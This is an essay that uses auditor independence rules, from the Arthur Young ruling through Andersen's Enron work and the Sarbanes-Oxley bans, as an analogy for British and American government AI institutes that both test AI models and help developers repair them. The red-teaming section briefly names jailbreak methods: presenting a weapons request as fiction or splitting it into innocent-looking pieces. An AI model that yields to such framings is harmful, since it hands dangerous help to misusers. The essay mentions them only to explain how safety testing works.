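# Auditor independence rules on non-audit services as an analogy for government AI institutes

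## What auditors and government AI institutes do

Auditor independence rules restrict the other work that an accounting firm may do for a company whose financial statements it examines. Accountants call the company the audit client and the other work, such as consulting, system design and tax advice, non-audit services. The best-known restrictions, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, bar accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The concern is that a firm that has helped a company, and hopes to keep doing so, may judge it too kindly.

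Since 2023, Britain and the United States have each had a government institute that, like an accounting firm, both assesses companies' work and helps them improve it. The institutes test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in the protections around them. They also work with the developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to make the models more secure. The analogy is imperfect because the institutes are publicly funded and have no consulting contracts to win. But accountants, regulators and scholars have argued for decades over whether one body can help a company and then assess it, while the argument about AI institutes has barely begun.

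### What an audit is, and who pays for it

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which set out what the company earned, owns and owes. Managers have reasons to make the figures look good, and outside investors cannot inspect the books. US securities law therefore requires publicly held corporations to file their statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, and SEC regulations require an independent certified public accountant to audit them.

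The U.S. Supreme Court described the procedure in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The auditor examines a company's books and records to determine whether its financial statements follow generally accepted accounting principles, the profession's conventions for recording transactions. It issues an opinion on whether the statements, taken as a whole, fairly present the company's position. An unqualified opinion means they do. A qualified opinion means they do except for some stated departure or uncertainty, and an adverse opinion means the company has materially misstated something. An auditor that cannot learn enough to judge issues a disclaimer.

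Much of an audit depends on judgment. The disputed papers in the Arthur Young case, for example, concerned the money a company sets aside for tax it may turn out to owe. To decide whether this reserve is large enough, the auditor reviews the tax returns, listens to managers explain their more aggressive positions, often works through a worst case, and estimates the cost and likelihood of each contingency. A friendly auditor can make these estimates quite generous without appearing to lie.

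Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company being audited pays for it. In *Accounting's Big Lie*, the watchdog group POGO calls this a fundamental conflict of interest because auditors have a strong motive to keep their clients happy. The law allows this conflict, and the rules on non-audit services deal with the further conflicts that arise when an audit firm also sells its client other services.

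### Independence in fact and in appearance

In the Arthur Young case, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, found $7,830 of questionable payments at the oil company Amerada Hess, opened a criminal investigation, and demanded the files of the company's auditor, Arthur Young. Amerada told the firm not to comply. An appeals court protected the auditor's papers on tax reserves because it feared that companies would otherwise be less candid with their auditors. It modeled this protection on the one for a lawyer's preparatory work for a client.

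The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the comparison between auditors and lawyers. A lawyer is the client's advocate, whereas an auditor who certifies public reports takes on a "public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" and owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, stockholders and the investing public. The Court called this a "public watchdog" function and held that the accountant must "maintain total independence from the client at all times".

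The Court also answered the worry about candour. An auditor who suspects that managers are holding something back cannot give an unqualified opinion, and investors take anything less as a sign that there may be a problem. The Court reasoned that responsible managers would not run that risk to hide a doubtful tax position. An auditor can therefore get access to the records without being on friendly terms with the client.

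In a footnote the Court added that accurate financial statements are not enough, because "the public must also *perceive* them as being accurate". If investors came to see the auditor as the company's advocate, the audit might lose its value even if the work was honest. Accountants similarly distinguish independence in fact, which means the auditor's judgment is unbiased, from independence in appearance, which means an informed outsider would believe it is unbiased. An auditor can have one without the other. A scrupulous auditor whose sister runs the client's finance department may be independent in fact but will not appear so. An auditor who takes a well-hidden bribe appears independent but is not. Because outsiders can see an auditor's relationships but not its state of mind, independence rules mostly govern relationships.

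The watchdog passage has limited authority here because the dispute was over whether the IRS could read some papers, and the Court was not asked whether consulting corrupts an audit. A firm paid by its client also cannot literally have "total independence" from it. The case establishes whom the auditor serves and why appearances count, but not which services an auditor can safely provide.

### Two chances, multiplied

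For that question the most useful starting point is a definition by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report that breach. In symbols:

*audit quality = P(discovers a misstatement) × P(reports it, given that it has discovered it)*

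An auditor's chance of discovering an error depends on its skill, effort and access, while its chance of reporting an error it has found depends on its independence, meaning its willingness to displease the client. The chance that an error is both found and reported is the product of the two, so skill at finding errors is useless in an auditor that never reports them.

Helping a client might make an auditor more likely to discover errors, because a firm that has designed a company's systems knows where to look for them. But the auditor might also be less likely to report those errors, because doing so would mean criticising its own work and risking a valued relationship.

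Whether consulting work helps investors depends on how much it raises discovery and how much it cuts reporting. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor that does no other work for its client finds 60% of misstatements and reports 95% of those, so 57% of all misstatements are reported. If consulting work raises discovery to 80% but cuts reporting to 70%, the share falls to 56%, and investors are very slightly worse off even though the auditor is much better informed. If reporting falls only to 80%, the share rises to 64% and investors are better off. The definition doesn't establish which case is more common.

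The reference to the market's assessment also matters, because a reader of an audit opinion can't observe either probability and has to guess at both. A non-audit service can therefore make the opinion less valuable to that reader even if it doesn't affect the auditor's honesty.

### The British institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as the successor to its Frontier AI Taskforce, and on 14 February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute, still abbreviated AISI. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, and lists collaboration with AI companies "to improve their safety and security" as part of its work.

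In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology justified the new body partly on grounds similar to those for external audits. It argued that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, that no outsider could verify the results, and that government could supply evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". The department also said the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

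AISI also has no power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it relies on developers' goodwill, which proved fragile in autumn 2026, when a White House request interrupted its early access for 17 days. This contrasts sharply with Arthur Young. A listed company needs an auditor's opinion and suffers if the opinion is poor, so its auditor can insist on seeing the records, but no law obliges a developer to obtain AISI's opinion.

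### The American institute

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. The US government announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The federal government then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The body's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is still the more familiar name, and the centre did most of its recent work under it.

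CAISI is much smaller than AISI. ABC News put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Transformer added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to reach about $15 million for 2026 (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*), and the think tank IFP also puts the figure at $15 million. By Transformer's estimate, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Axios reported that oversight then stayed with the director of NIST (*Scoop*, 2026).

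Its access to models is also voluntary. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute* dates the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and collaborative research, and tasks it with evaluating models for national security risks and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Transformer points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it.

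### Red-teaming, where testing and helping meet

Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing a model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters on user inputs and model outputs, and ban accounts that break the rules. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer testing safeguards might present a request for help with a weapon as fiction, or split it into innocent-looking pieces, and record which versions the model answers.

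In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. When red-teaming a model, its experts sometimes work through fixed steps of a scenario, such as the stages of a particular crime, and sometimes start from a broad goal and see how far they can get with the model. Automated tests take a few days, while a full exercise with human experts can take several weeks, and AISI usually tries each scenario only once. Red-teaming therefore examines a narrow set of risks in depth and can easily miss a weakness elsewhere.

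A successful attack is evidence that a safeguard is weak, which a government or a member of the public might want to know. The developer can also use the result to repair the safeguard. AISI intends this, and gave improvement after "feedback on specific adversarial attacks" as an example of the benefits of outside testing. Auditors also ask clients to correct errors they find. But repeated rounds of attack and repair can involve an institute more deeply in the developer's work, because when it tests the repaired safeguard, it may be assessing something that its own advice has shaped.

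British ministers describe testing AI models and helping to fix them as a single activity. In a March 2026 written answer to Parliament, headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, said that AISI works with developers to measure what their models can do and to "recommend risk mitigations". In a statement published by Computer Weekly, he spoke of working directly with developers to test systems, "find vulnerabilities and fix them".

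### The question

In 2024, the AI Security Institute listed both roles among the purposes of third-party evaluators. It wrote that outside evaluations can verify companies' claims and will often have legitimacy through their independence and "absence of conflicts of interest". It added that they support public confidence by removing conflicts "real or perceived", which is nearly the same as the accountants' distinction between independence in fact and in appearance. The next item on the list is improving the safety of systems by acting as a "constructive partner" to developers.

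AISI did not say how the two fit together. It added that the science was too young for evaluations to serve as certification, which lowered the stakes. An assessor that certifies nothing promises less than an auditor does, but people may still rely on its reports. If AISI finds a weakness in a developer's safeguards, advises on the repair, tests the result and reports that it held, should outsiders believe the report as readily as if AISI had never helped?

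## What Arthur Andersen did for Enron and why it led to a ban

US regulators tried to restrict auditors' consulting a year before Enron collapsed, but the accounting firms negotiated the most important part out of the plan. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 made the case for a ban look obvious. The company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from its other work for Enron than from the audit, and had approved accounting that proved badly wrong. It is less clear that the consulting caused the bad audits. This matters for the comparison with AI institutes because they sell no consulting, so if fees were the only problem at Enron, we can learn little about them from the case.

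### The growth of consulting

According to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000), the five largest accounting firms, known as the Big Five, earned more than $15 billion in the US from consulting and similar services in 1999. That was half of their total US revenue, up from 13% in 1981. Between 1993 and 1999, this revenue grew by 26% a year, while audit revenue grew by 9% a year.

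Most of the consulting money came from companies the firms did not audit. Consulting for audit clients brought in only about 10% of the firms' revenue, and almost three-quarters of audit clients bought no consulting from their auditor. But the share that paid their auditor more for consulting than for the audit had more than tripled in two years, to 4.6%.

The SEC saw two separate dangers. The first was dependence, because an auditor with a valuable consulting contract has more to lose by displeasing the managers who award it. The second was self-review, because an auditor who valued an important asset in June is unlikely to question that figure in December, even if the client paid little for the valuation. Limiting fees would reduce dependence but not self-review, while banning particular services would stop auditors from checking their own work but could leave them dependent on whatever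 lucrative work was still legal.

A single client can also matter more than the firms' total revenues suggest. The SEC cited research suggesting that the partner in charge of an audit, and the local office, can gain more by going along with a client's aggressive accounting than they would lose if the audit failed. They receive most of the income, while everyone in the firm shares the damage to its reputation. At the SEC's hearings, the law professor John Coffee added that auditors had less to fear from lawsuits than before. In 1994 the Supreme Court had ended private suits against those who only aid a securities fraud, and a 1995 law made accountants less worthwhile to sue by limiting them to their own share of the damages.

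Some in the profession were open about the new priorities. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had issued a guide called *Make Audits Pay*, which taught auditors to become "business advisers" and described such an adviser as "a client advocate". The Supreme Court had ruled out that role for auditors in the Arthur Young case.

### The fight over the 2000 rule

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993, took the problem to the heads of the Big Five in 2000. He recalled in a Frontline interview, *Arthur Levitt* (2002), that KPMG, Deloitte and Arthur Andersen told him, "We're going to war with you," while Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers agreed to work with him on new rules.

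The SEC published its proposal that June. It listed ten services that would make an auditor no longer independent, and existing rules already forbade most of them. The costly addition was a ban on most information systems consulting for audit clients.

The firms had a respectable argument for being allowed to consult for audit clients. Congress had already accepted a conflict of interest when it chose private auditors, paid by the companies they audit, over government ones. Such consulting was a modest part of the firms' business, and a ruined reputation would cost them far more than any contract. The firms also insisted, according to CFO magazine, that no auditor would risk a lawsuit to protect a colleague's consulting fee. Above all, nobody had shown that consulting made audits worse. In an April letter to Levitt, the House Commerce Committee (2000) first asked what evidence the SEC had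 of this and whether it had ever traced a specific audit failure to consulting.

The SEC conceded that it had no conclusive proof that consulting biased auditors, and argued that it should not need any. Bias can seldom be proved. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, testified that in most of his cases it was impossible to tell whether money had influenced the auditor's opinion. The SEC wrote that demanding an audit failure for every loss of independence was like demanding that every breach of a fire code end in a catastrophic fire. This is a good argument for acting without proof, but it doesn't show how much harm the consulting was doing.

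The agency also relied on appearances. It cited a survey in which 94% of the financial analysts who gave an opinion thought that large fees for non-audit services were likely to compromise an audit. The accountants' institute had its own poll, in which 91% of investors considered audited statements credible. Investors can trust audits in general and still distrust this practice, so neither figure did much to settle the question.

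By Levitt's account, politics decided the outcome. The firms hired at least seven lobbying companies. The April letter had ended with a hint of hearings on the SEC's oversight of accountants, which Levitt took as a threat. Members of Congress later warned him that the SEC might lose its funding if it went ahead. In a September letter to Congress, Levitt (2000) complained that parts of the profession were seeking legislation to interfere with the rule. In an October letter released by the SEC (2000), he asked congressional leaders not to intervene.

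The SEC and the firms reached a deal the day before the vote on 15 November. Investment Executive's *Accounting firms SEC agree on rule to limit conflicts of interest*, which relayed a New York Times report, described talks that collapsed on the Monday night and resumed the next morning. The ban on information systems work was gone. Mayer Brown's *The SEC's New Rules On Auditor Independence* (2001) sets out the terms:

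- An auditor could still design a client's financial information systems, provided that the client's managers made the important decisions and took responsibility for the result.
- At all but small companies, an auditor could do up to 40% of the internal audit work on accounting controls. This limit would not begin until August 2002.
- Companies had to publish what they paid their auditor for the audit, for information systems and for everything else.
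- They also had to state whether the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, had considered the effect on independence. They did not have to state what it had concluded.

Andersen found the rule acceptable. Its worldwide chief executive, Lou Salvatore, said in Accountancy Age's *SEC analysis SEC wins audit war* that the rule dealt with the firm's main concerns.

Becker (2001), the SEC's general counsel, gave a different account in *A Temperate Peace*. He maintained that the agency had wanted consensus from the start, because accountants would ignore a rule they felt outsiders had imposed on them. He also thought the threat from Congress had largely passed by November. Both men had reason to slant their accounts, since Becker was defending a new rule while still in office and Levitt was speaking after Enron had made the compromise embarrassing. They agree on what the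 SEC gave up, and Levitt said in 2002 that he would not make the same bargain again.

During the fight over restricting consulting, the head of one accounting firm suggested that the SEC wait until there was "a train wreck or a stockmarket crash". Enron collapsed 13 months after the vote.

### Andersen's work for Enron

Enron was the seventh-largest public company in the United States. A Senate subcommittee that investigated its collapse found that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, or $1 million a week. About $27 million of this was for consulting, which leaves about $25 million for the audit. Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees in 1999.

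Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing. Internal auditors check a company's controls for its managers and directors, and an outside auditor normally has to judge how good those controls are. Andersen did both jobs and advised on new deals, an arrangement Enron called an "integrated audit".

Enron's directors considered this a strength. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee for more than ten years, told the Senate that Enron paid "some pretty hefty fees" so that Andersen could be there when transactions began and get the accounting right. In DeAngelo's terms, he expected closeness to make the auditor more likely to discover errors. One director, the British accountant Lord Wakeham, worried that Andersen might be too close to Enron's managers. No director told the subcommittee they were concerned that the firm might be auditing its own work. The outside experts at the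 hearing were appalled, and one called the integrated audit a "horrible practice".

Andersen's most damaging advice to Enron was a small part of its bill. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry by three Enron directors, found that Andersen charged $5.7 million between 1997 and 2001 for advice on partnerships that kept debts and losses out of Enron's accounts.

### How Raptor I worked

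The partnerships relied on special purpose entities, which are companies set up for a single financial task. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could treat such an entity as a separate company and leave its debts off Enron's balance sheet if an independent owner controlled it. That owner also had to invest an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets and keep the money at risk.

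Enron created Raptor I in April 2000. It was supposed to be a hedge, a contract under which someone else agrees to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron owned stakes in other companies and had counted their rising prices as income. It wanted protection in case those prices fell, but the stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an ordinary hedge with another firm. Enron therefore set up its own counterparty, a special purpose entity called Talon.

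1. LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, put $30 million in cash into Talon. This served as the independent investment.
2. Enron supplied nearly everything else, mainly its own shares and rights to its own shares, worth about $537 million.
3. By an unwritten understanding, Talon would hedge nothing until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. To provide the money, Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option to sell it Enron shares at $57.50, when the market price was $68. Talon passed the $41 million on to LJM2.
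4. LJM2 now had its investment back with $11 million of profit, but on paper its $30 million was still at risk in Talon, so Talon still counted as an outsider.
5. Talon then promised to cover Enron's losses on investments with a face value of about $734 million. Fastow signed for Talon, and a fellow Enron executive signed for Enron.

If one of these investments lost $100 million, Talon would owe Enron $100 million, and Enron would record that debt as a gain, so its profits would not change. But Talon could pay only with the Enron shares that Enron had given it. Powers and his fellow directors said Enron was "hedging risk with itself", a line the Senate investigators quoted.

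The two sides agreed many of the contracts in mid-September 2000 but dated them 3 August, when shares in Avici Systems, one of Enron's largest holdings, stood at their all-time high of $162.50. The shares had fallen to $95 by the end of September, and the earlier date let Enron cancel out almost $75 million of losses that had already happened.

Enron built three more Raptors. Together, the Raptors produced more than 80% of the pre-tax profit Enron reported for the second half of 2000. The scheme could survive a fall in either the investments or Enron's shares, but not both at once. When the investments kept falling in October 2000, Enron promised to make up any loss Talon suffered if Enron's share price dropped below $81. Enron was now covering losses at the entity that was supposed to protect it from losses. It closed the Raptors in September 2001. The next month it announced a loss of $544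 million and cut the stated value of shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors and charged about $335,000 for the first months of that work, and about $1.3 million in all. When executives presented Raptor I to the board's finance committee, they listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk and cited Andersen's review as one reason not to worry. Andersen then audited the financial statements that contained the Raptor profits. An Andersen auditor who doubted those profits would have had to challenge a structure that colleagues had helped build and had told Enron was acceptable. Andersen did not decide until September 2001 that part of the accounting broke the rules. It then made Enron reverse that part, which caused the $1.2 billion reduction. Enron's accountants said that Andersen had approved the treatment that March, which Andersen apparently disputed.

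The inquiry had weaknesses. One of its three directors, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that approved Raptor I, although he took no part in judging the board. The directors saw only some of Andersen's papers and took accounting advice from Deloitte, a competitor of Andersen. Andersen (2002) dismissed their findings as "nothing more than a self-review", although Andersen had also reviewed its own work at Enron, and blamed bad business decisions by Enron's executives. Andersen may well have been right about the business decisions, since the inquiry did not set out to explain the bankruptcy. But the Senate investigators, who had Andersen's internal documents, also found that the firm had recommended the Raptor accounting it later rejected.

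### What Andersen's partners knew

Andersen knew Enron's accounting was risky. In 1999 and 2000 it put Enron in its highest category of client risk, and the 2000 assessment, signed by five partners, noted "form over substance transactions". David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, briefed Enron's audit committee in February 1999 on accounting that Andersen rated as high risk. He wrote on his own copy of the briefing paper that the firm was "on board with all of these", though many "push limits".

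On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, his income from LJM, and the profits Enron recorded by revaluing its own contracts, described in the email as "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron because Andersen seemed to have the right people and procedures to manage the risk. A week later, without passing on the partners' doubts, Duncan told the audit committee that the firm had checked Enron's disclosures about the partnerships and would issue an unqualified opinion.

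The following month Enron asked Andersen to remove Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of its accounting, from his role overseeing the Enron work. Andersen agreed. The directors told the Senate they had known nothing about it.

These episodes fit the second half of DeAngelo's formula, because Andersen's partners had seen the warning signs but were unwilling to report them. Other errors look more like failures of discovery. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had made a mistake in 1999 when it concluded that an earlier hedging vehicle met the 3% rule. Another partnership, Chewco, also fell short of 3%. When Enron corrected its accounts for these two in November 2001, its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 fell by almost a fifth. Andersen declined to discuss Chewco with the inquiry, so the inquiry's findings don't establish whether the auditors were careless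 or chose to ignore the problem.

In October 2001, as the SEC began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents. The Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002, and in June a jury convicted it of obstructing the SEC's investigation. Clients had already begun to leave, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies that summer. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, but by then little of the firm remained. The criminal case is the most famous part of the story, but it is the least useful here because it concerned the destruction of documents, and no jury ever decided whether consulting had corrupted the audits.

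At a 2002 hearing, Senator Robert Bennett, who had opposed the 2000 rule, suggested to Levitt that companies saved money by hiring their auditors as consultants. Levitt reminded him that he had once asked for a smoking gun, and said that the gun had since exploded. In July Congress passed the ban as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two years earlier, Michael Oxley, one of the two men the act is named after, had signed the House committee's letter demanding evidence from Levitt.

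### What a ban would have changed

Levitt believed that consulting fees had compromised the audit. The fees were large enough to influence people. Managers could also quietly punish an auditor by cutting its consulting contract, a threat that a ban would have removed. A company can cut such a contract without explaining itself to shareholders, while dismissing its auditor attracts attention.

A ban on consulting would have halved the fees Andersen's Houston office stood to lose, but Enron would still have been a large client. The audit alone brought in about $25 million a year, and Levitt thought Enron was probably the only account of the senior Andersen partner in Houston. He described the big firms as collections of "separate fiefdoms", with too little central control to stop an office from doing whatever such a client wanted. The ban also would not have protected Bass, whom Andersen removed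 at Enron's request. To prevent that, a firm has to give its internal critics authority that neither the client nor the local partner can take away.

Weak accounting rules also played a part, and a ban on consulting could not fix them. Levitt complained that the body that sets US accounting standards had tried for 15 years to write a rule that would have stopped Enron from hiding debts in subsidiaries, but had given in to pressure from companies and Congress. The 3% test made it easy for companies to set up vehicles like Talon. But weak rules do not explain why Andersen approved vehicles that failed even that test.

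The two staffs were also close. Andersen's people worked with Enron's every day, and Duncan's phrase "on board" is how people talk about a shared project. A ban would have removed the consultants and internal auditors and probably loosened these ties, but the audit team would have stayed, under a partner who had led the Enron work since 1997.

All of these explanations can be checked against the conduct of Enron's lawyers, directors and credit rating agencies, who also failed as watchdogs although none of them was selling consulting alongside an audit. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which was not Enron's auditor, gave an opinion supporting the value that Raptor I placed on Enron's shares. Some of the directors did take consulting fees from Enron, but most of these people and firms had a simpler reason to be agreeable, since Enron was a large, admired company that paid well. A ban on auditors' consulting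 would not remove that reason.

The strongest case for a ban is the problem of self-review, where auditors check their own firm's work. The size of the fee hardly matters here. Even if Andersen had advised Enron on the Raptors for free, its auditors would still have had to tell Enron, and their own colleagues, that the advice was wrong. Andersen's $1.3 million fee for that work was small compared with the $52 million Enron paid it in 2000, so a cap on consulting fees would probably have allowed it. The SEC's 2000 list of restricted services would not have stopped it either, because the list did not cover advice on how to structure a transaction and account for it. Auditors answer accounting questions as an ordinary part of their job, and it is hard to say when answering a question becomes designing the transaction. Only a ban broad enough to cover such advice would have kept Andersen from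 auditing its own work.

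## How the audit rules sort permitted services from forbidden ones

The ban Congress passed in 2002 was narrower than that. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids an accounting firm to provide nine categories of service to a company while auditing it. The firm may do other work for the client if the client's audit committee approves it first. Congress left the details to the markets regulator, and they appear in the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, a rule of January 2003. In practice, a firm deciding whether to take a job has to answer four questions:

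1. Does the firm audit this company? If not, the restrictions on services don't apply.
2. Does the service fall into one of the nine categories? If so, the firm must refuse it, with a narrow exception for work the audit will not touch.
3. Would a reasonable investor who knew all the facts doubt that the firm could still judge the client impartially? If so, the firm must refuse even a service that is not on the list.
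4. Has the audit committee approved the work? If not, the firm may not start.

The effects of providing a forbidden service are hard to undo. Under *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), the SEC staff's answers to common questions, a firm that kept a client's books in one year cannot re-audit that year's accounts later, even if it has since stopped the bookkeeping and become independent again.

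### The principles and the general test

The SEC based its restrictions on three principles, which bar an auditor from acting as the client's management, auditing its own work or serving as the client's advocate. The rule against acting as management also partly guards against self-review, because an auditor who makes a company's decisions will later have to judge the results.

SEC staff apply a fourth principle, that an auditor may not share an interest with its client. They still quote a letter the SEC sent to Arthur Andersen in 1989 about auditors who enter profit-sharing ventures with the companies they audit. The SEC wrote that such an auditor's interest is to some degree "wedded to that of its client" and considered the auditor's independence impaired even if the audit was objective.

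Auditors must also meet a general standard. The SEC will not accept an auditor as independent if the auditor is not "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor is not. The first condition covers independence in fact, and the second covers independence in appearance. Because the test assumes a fully informed investor, a firm cannot defend a relationship by pointing out that nobody knows about it. By the same logic, suspicion based on a misunderstanding should not count against the firm.

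The general standard covers relationships that involve no forbidden service. If a client owes its auditor a large sum for past work, the auditor has a stake in how well the client does. Frequent gifts or entertainment may be signs of a close friendship. An auditor might also bid for consulting work that it could legally begin only after the audit ends. SEC staff warn that the bid alone could compromise the firm's independence, because the audit team might give in to the client's managers to win the contract.

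### The nine categories

The table gives an example from each category and the main principle behind it. The principles overlap, and several services offend more than one.

| Category in section 201 | Example of a forbidden service | Main principle |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Keeping the client's ledgers or drafting its financial statements | Auditing one's own work |
| Financial information systems | Designing the software that produces the figures in the accounts | Auditing one's own work |
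| Appraisals and valuations | Valuing unfinished research that the client acquired in a merger | Auditing one's own work |
| Actuarial services | Calculating the reserves an insurer needs for its policies | Auditing one's own work |
| Internal audit | Taking over the client's own checks on its accounting controls | Auditing one's own work; acting as management |
| Management and human resources | Serving as a temporary director, or recruiting an executive | Acting as management |
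| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | Selling the client's shares to investors | Sharing an interest; advocacy |
| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | Helping the client's lawyers defend it against an SEC investigation | Advocacy |
| Anything else the audit oversight board forbids by regulation | Left open | Any |

The board in the last row is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of public companies and sets standards for them. Congress gave it the power to add services to the prohibited list, which avoided the need to amend the law whenever accounting firms began selling a new service.

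The SEC banned auditors from keeping their clients' books because a firm that reported an error in its own bookkeeping could lose the bookkeeping contract or be sued. The reasoning on recruitment is similar, since an auditor who helped choose a finance director would be reluctant to say that the director was bad at the job.

The first five categories share an exception. A firm may provide the service if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not examine the results. The SEC presumes that it will. Its staff do not let a firm keep a subsidiary's books on the grounds that the subsidiary is too small to matter to the group's accounts, because deciding what is too small to matter is itself part of an audit.

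The rules can permit one product and forbid another that looks almost identical. Some accounting firms sell software for preparing tax returns, and an audit client may buy it with its audit committee's approval. Some of the same firms sell an extra module that uses the same information to calculate the tax figures in the company's financial statements. SEC staff treat selling that module to an audit client as designing a financial information system, which the rules forbid. This applies whether the module connects to the client's ledger or an employee types in the results by hand, because either way the auditor would later have to examine figures its own product had generated.

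For expert services, the purpose of the work matters more than its content. An audit committee that suspects a subsidiary of misstating its inventory may ask the auditor to investigate. The auditor may not do similar forensic work for lawyers defending the company against regulators, because it would be helping one side win. If a lawsuit begins after the auditor finishes an investigation for the committee, the auditor may testify about what it found.

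SEC staff concluded that an auditor may not translate a client's filings into English, because choosing words on management's behalf involves judgment and the auditor might end up reviewing its own choices. This is a strict reading, since translation seems far removed from accounting.

### What stays allowed

Tax work is the largest exception. The SEC let auditors keep preparing tax returns, giving tax advice and doing tax planning, partly because accounting firms had always done this for audit clients and the tax authority can check any return. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted to ban all tax work, while others argued that it improved audits.

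An auditor may not, however, represent a client in tax court. The SEC also told audit committees to be careful about hiring an auditor for a transaction the auditor had recommended, if the transaction's only business purpose might be tax avoidance and the law might not support its tax treatment.

Auditors may also still advise a company on how to account for a planned transaction. The SEC classified this advice as a non-audit service that needs the audit committee's approval. The rules therefore close only part of the gap that mattered at Enron.

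### The conditions on permitted work

Pre-approval takes the decision away from the managers who want the service. The audit committee can approve each job separately or adopt a policy that approves certain jobs in advance, but the policy has to describe particular services. SEC staff ruled out policies that approve a broad category, such as "tax compliance services", or any service below a certain price. They consider a policy too vague if a manager would have to judge whether a proposed job fits it, because the committee has then in effect handed its decision to management.

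The rules make a small allowance for oversights. The committee can approve a service late if nobody recognised it as a non-audit service when the work was agreed, someone brings it to the committee promptly, and the committee approves it before the audit is finished. Together, these services may not cost more than 5% of what the client pays the auditor that year.

Companies must publish the fees they pay their auditor in more detail than the 2000 rule required. Mondaq's *SEC Approves Adoption of Rules Implementing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* lists the four headings: audit fees, audit-related fees, tax fees and all other fees. Investors can use these figures to judge how much money an auditor would lose if the company dropped it.

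The SEC also restricted how firms pay audit partners. Partners may share in the whole firm's profits, including those from consulting, but the firm may not reward them for selling other services to the companies they audit. This reduces their personal stake in keeping a client happy.

Partner rotation is meant to bring a fresh look at the accounts. The lead partner, and the partner who reviews the lead partner's work, must leave an audit after five years and stay away for another five. Other senior audit partners must leave after seven years and stay away for two. If a partner moves to a new firm and the client follows, the years already served still count. The SEC had wanted to rotate more people, but one commenter calculated that the audit of a single multinational client would have to rotate 181 partners in 88 countries, and the final rule left out most specialists and the partners at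 smaller subsidiaries. The accounting firm itself does not have to rotate. The SEC noted concerns that changing firms would lose the auditors' knowledge of the client, and Congress ordered further study of firm rotation.

The cooling-off period covers auditors who go to work for a client. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, for example as chief financial officer, the audit firm loses its independence unless it has completed one annual audit since that person left the team. Former colleagues might find it hard to challenge someone they used to work for, and the new executive knows how the audit team operates. The rule applies to the two most senior partners regardless of their hours, and to other team members only if they spent more than ten hours on the audit.

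This period can last longer than the one year named in the law, because it depends on when the company files its annual reports. In the SEC's example, someone who last worked on the audit in March 2003 could not take such a job until March 2005. The penalty falls on the accounting firm, which can no longer audit the client, so the firm has a reason to keep track of where its staff go.

### From finding a weakness to repairing it

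Auditors may criticise a client's controls but may not build them. Controls are the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as requiring two people to sign large payments.

Suppose an auditor examining how a manufacturer pays its bills finds that one clerk can both add suppliers to the payment system and approve payments to them. The clerk could invent a supplier and keep the money. Looking for weaknesses like this is ordinary audit work, because auditing standards require the auditor to understand the client's controls. The auditor may report the problem to the managers and the audit committee.

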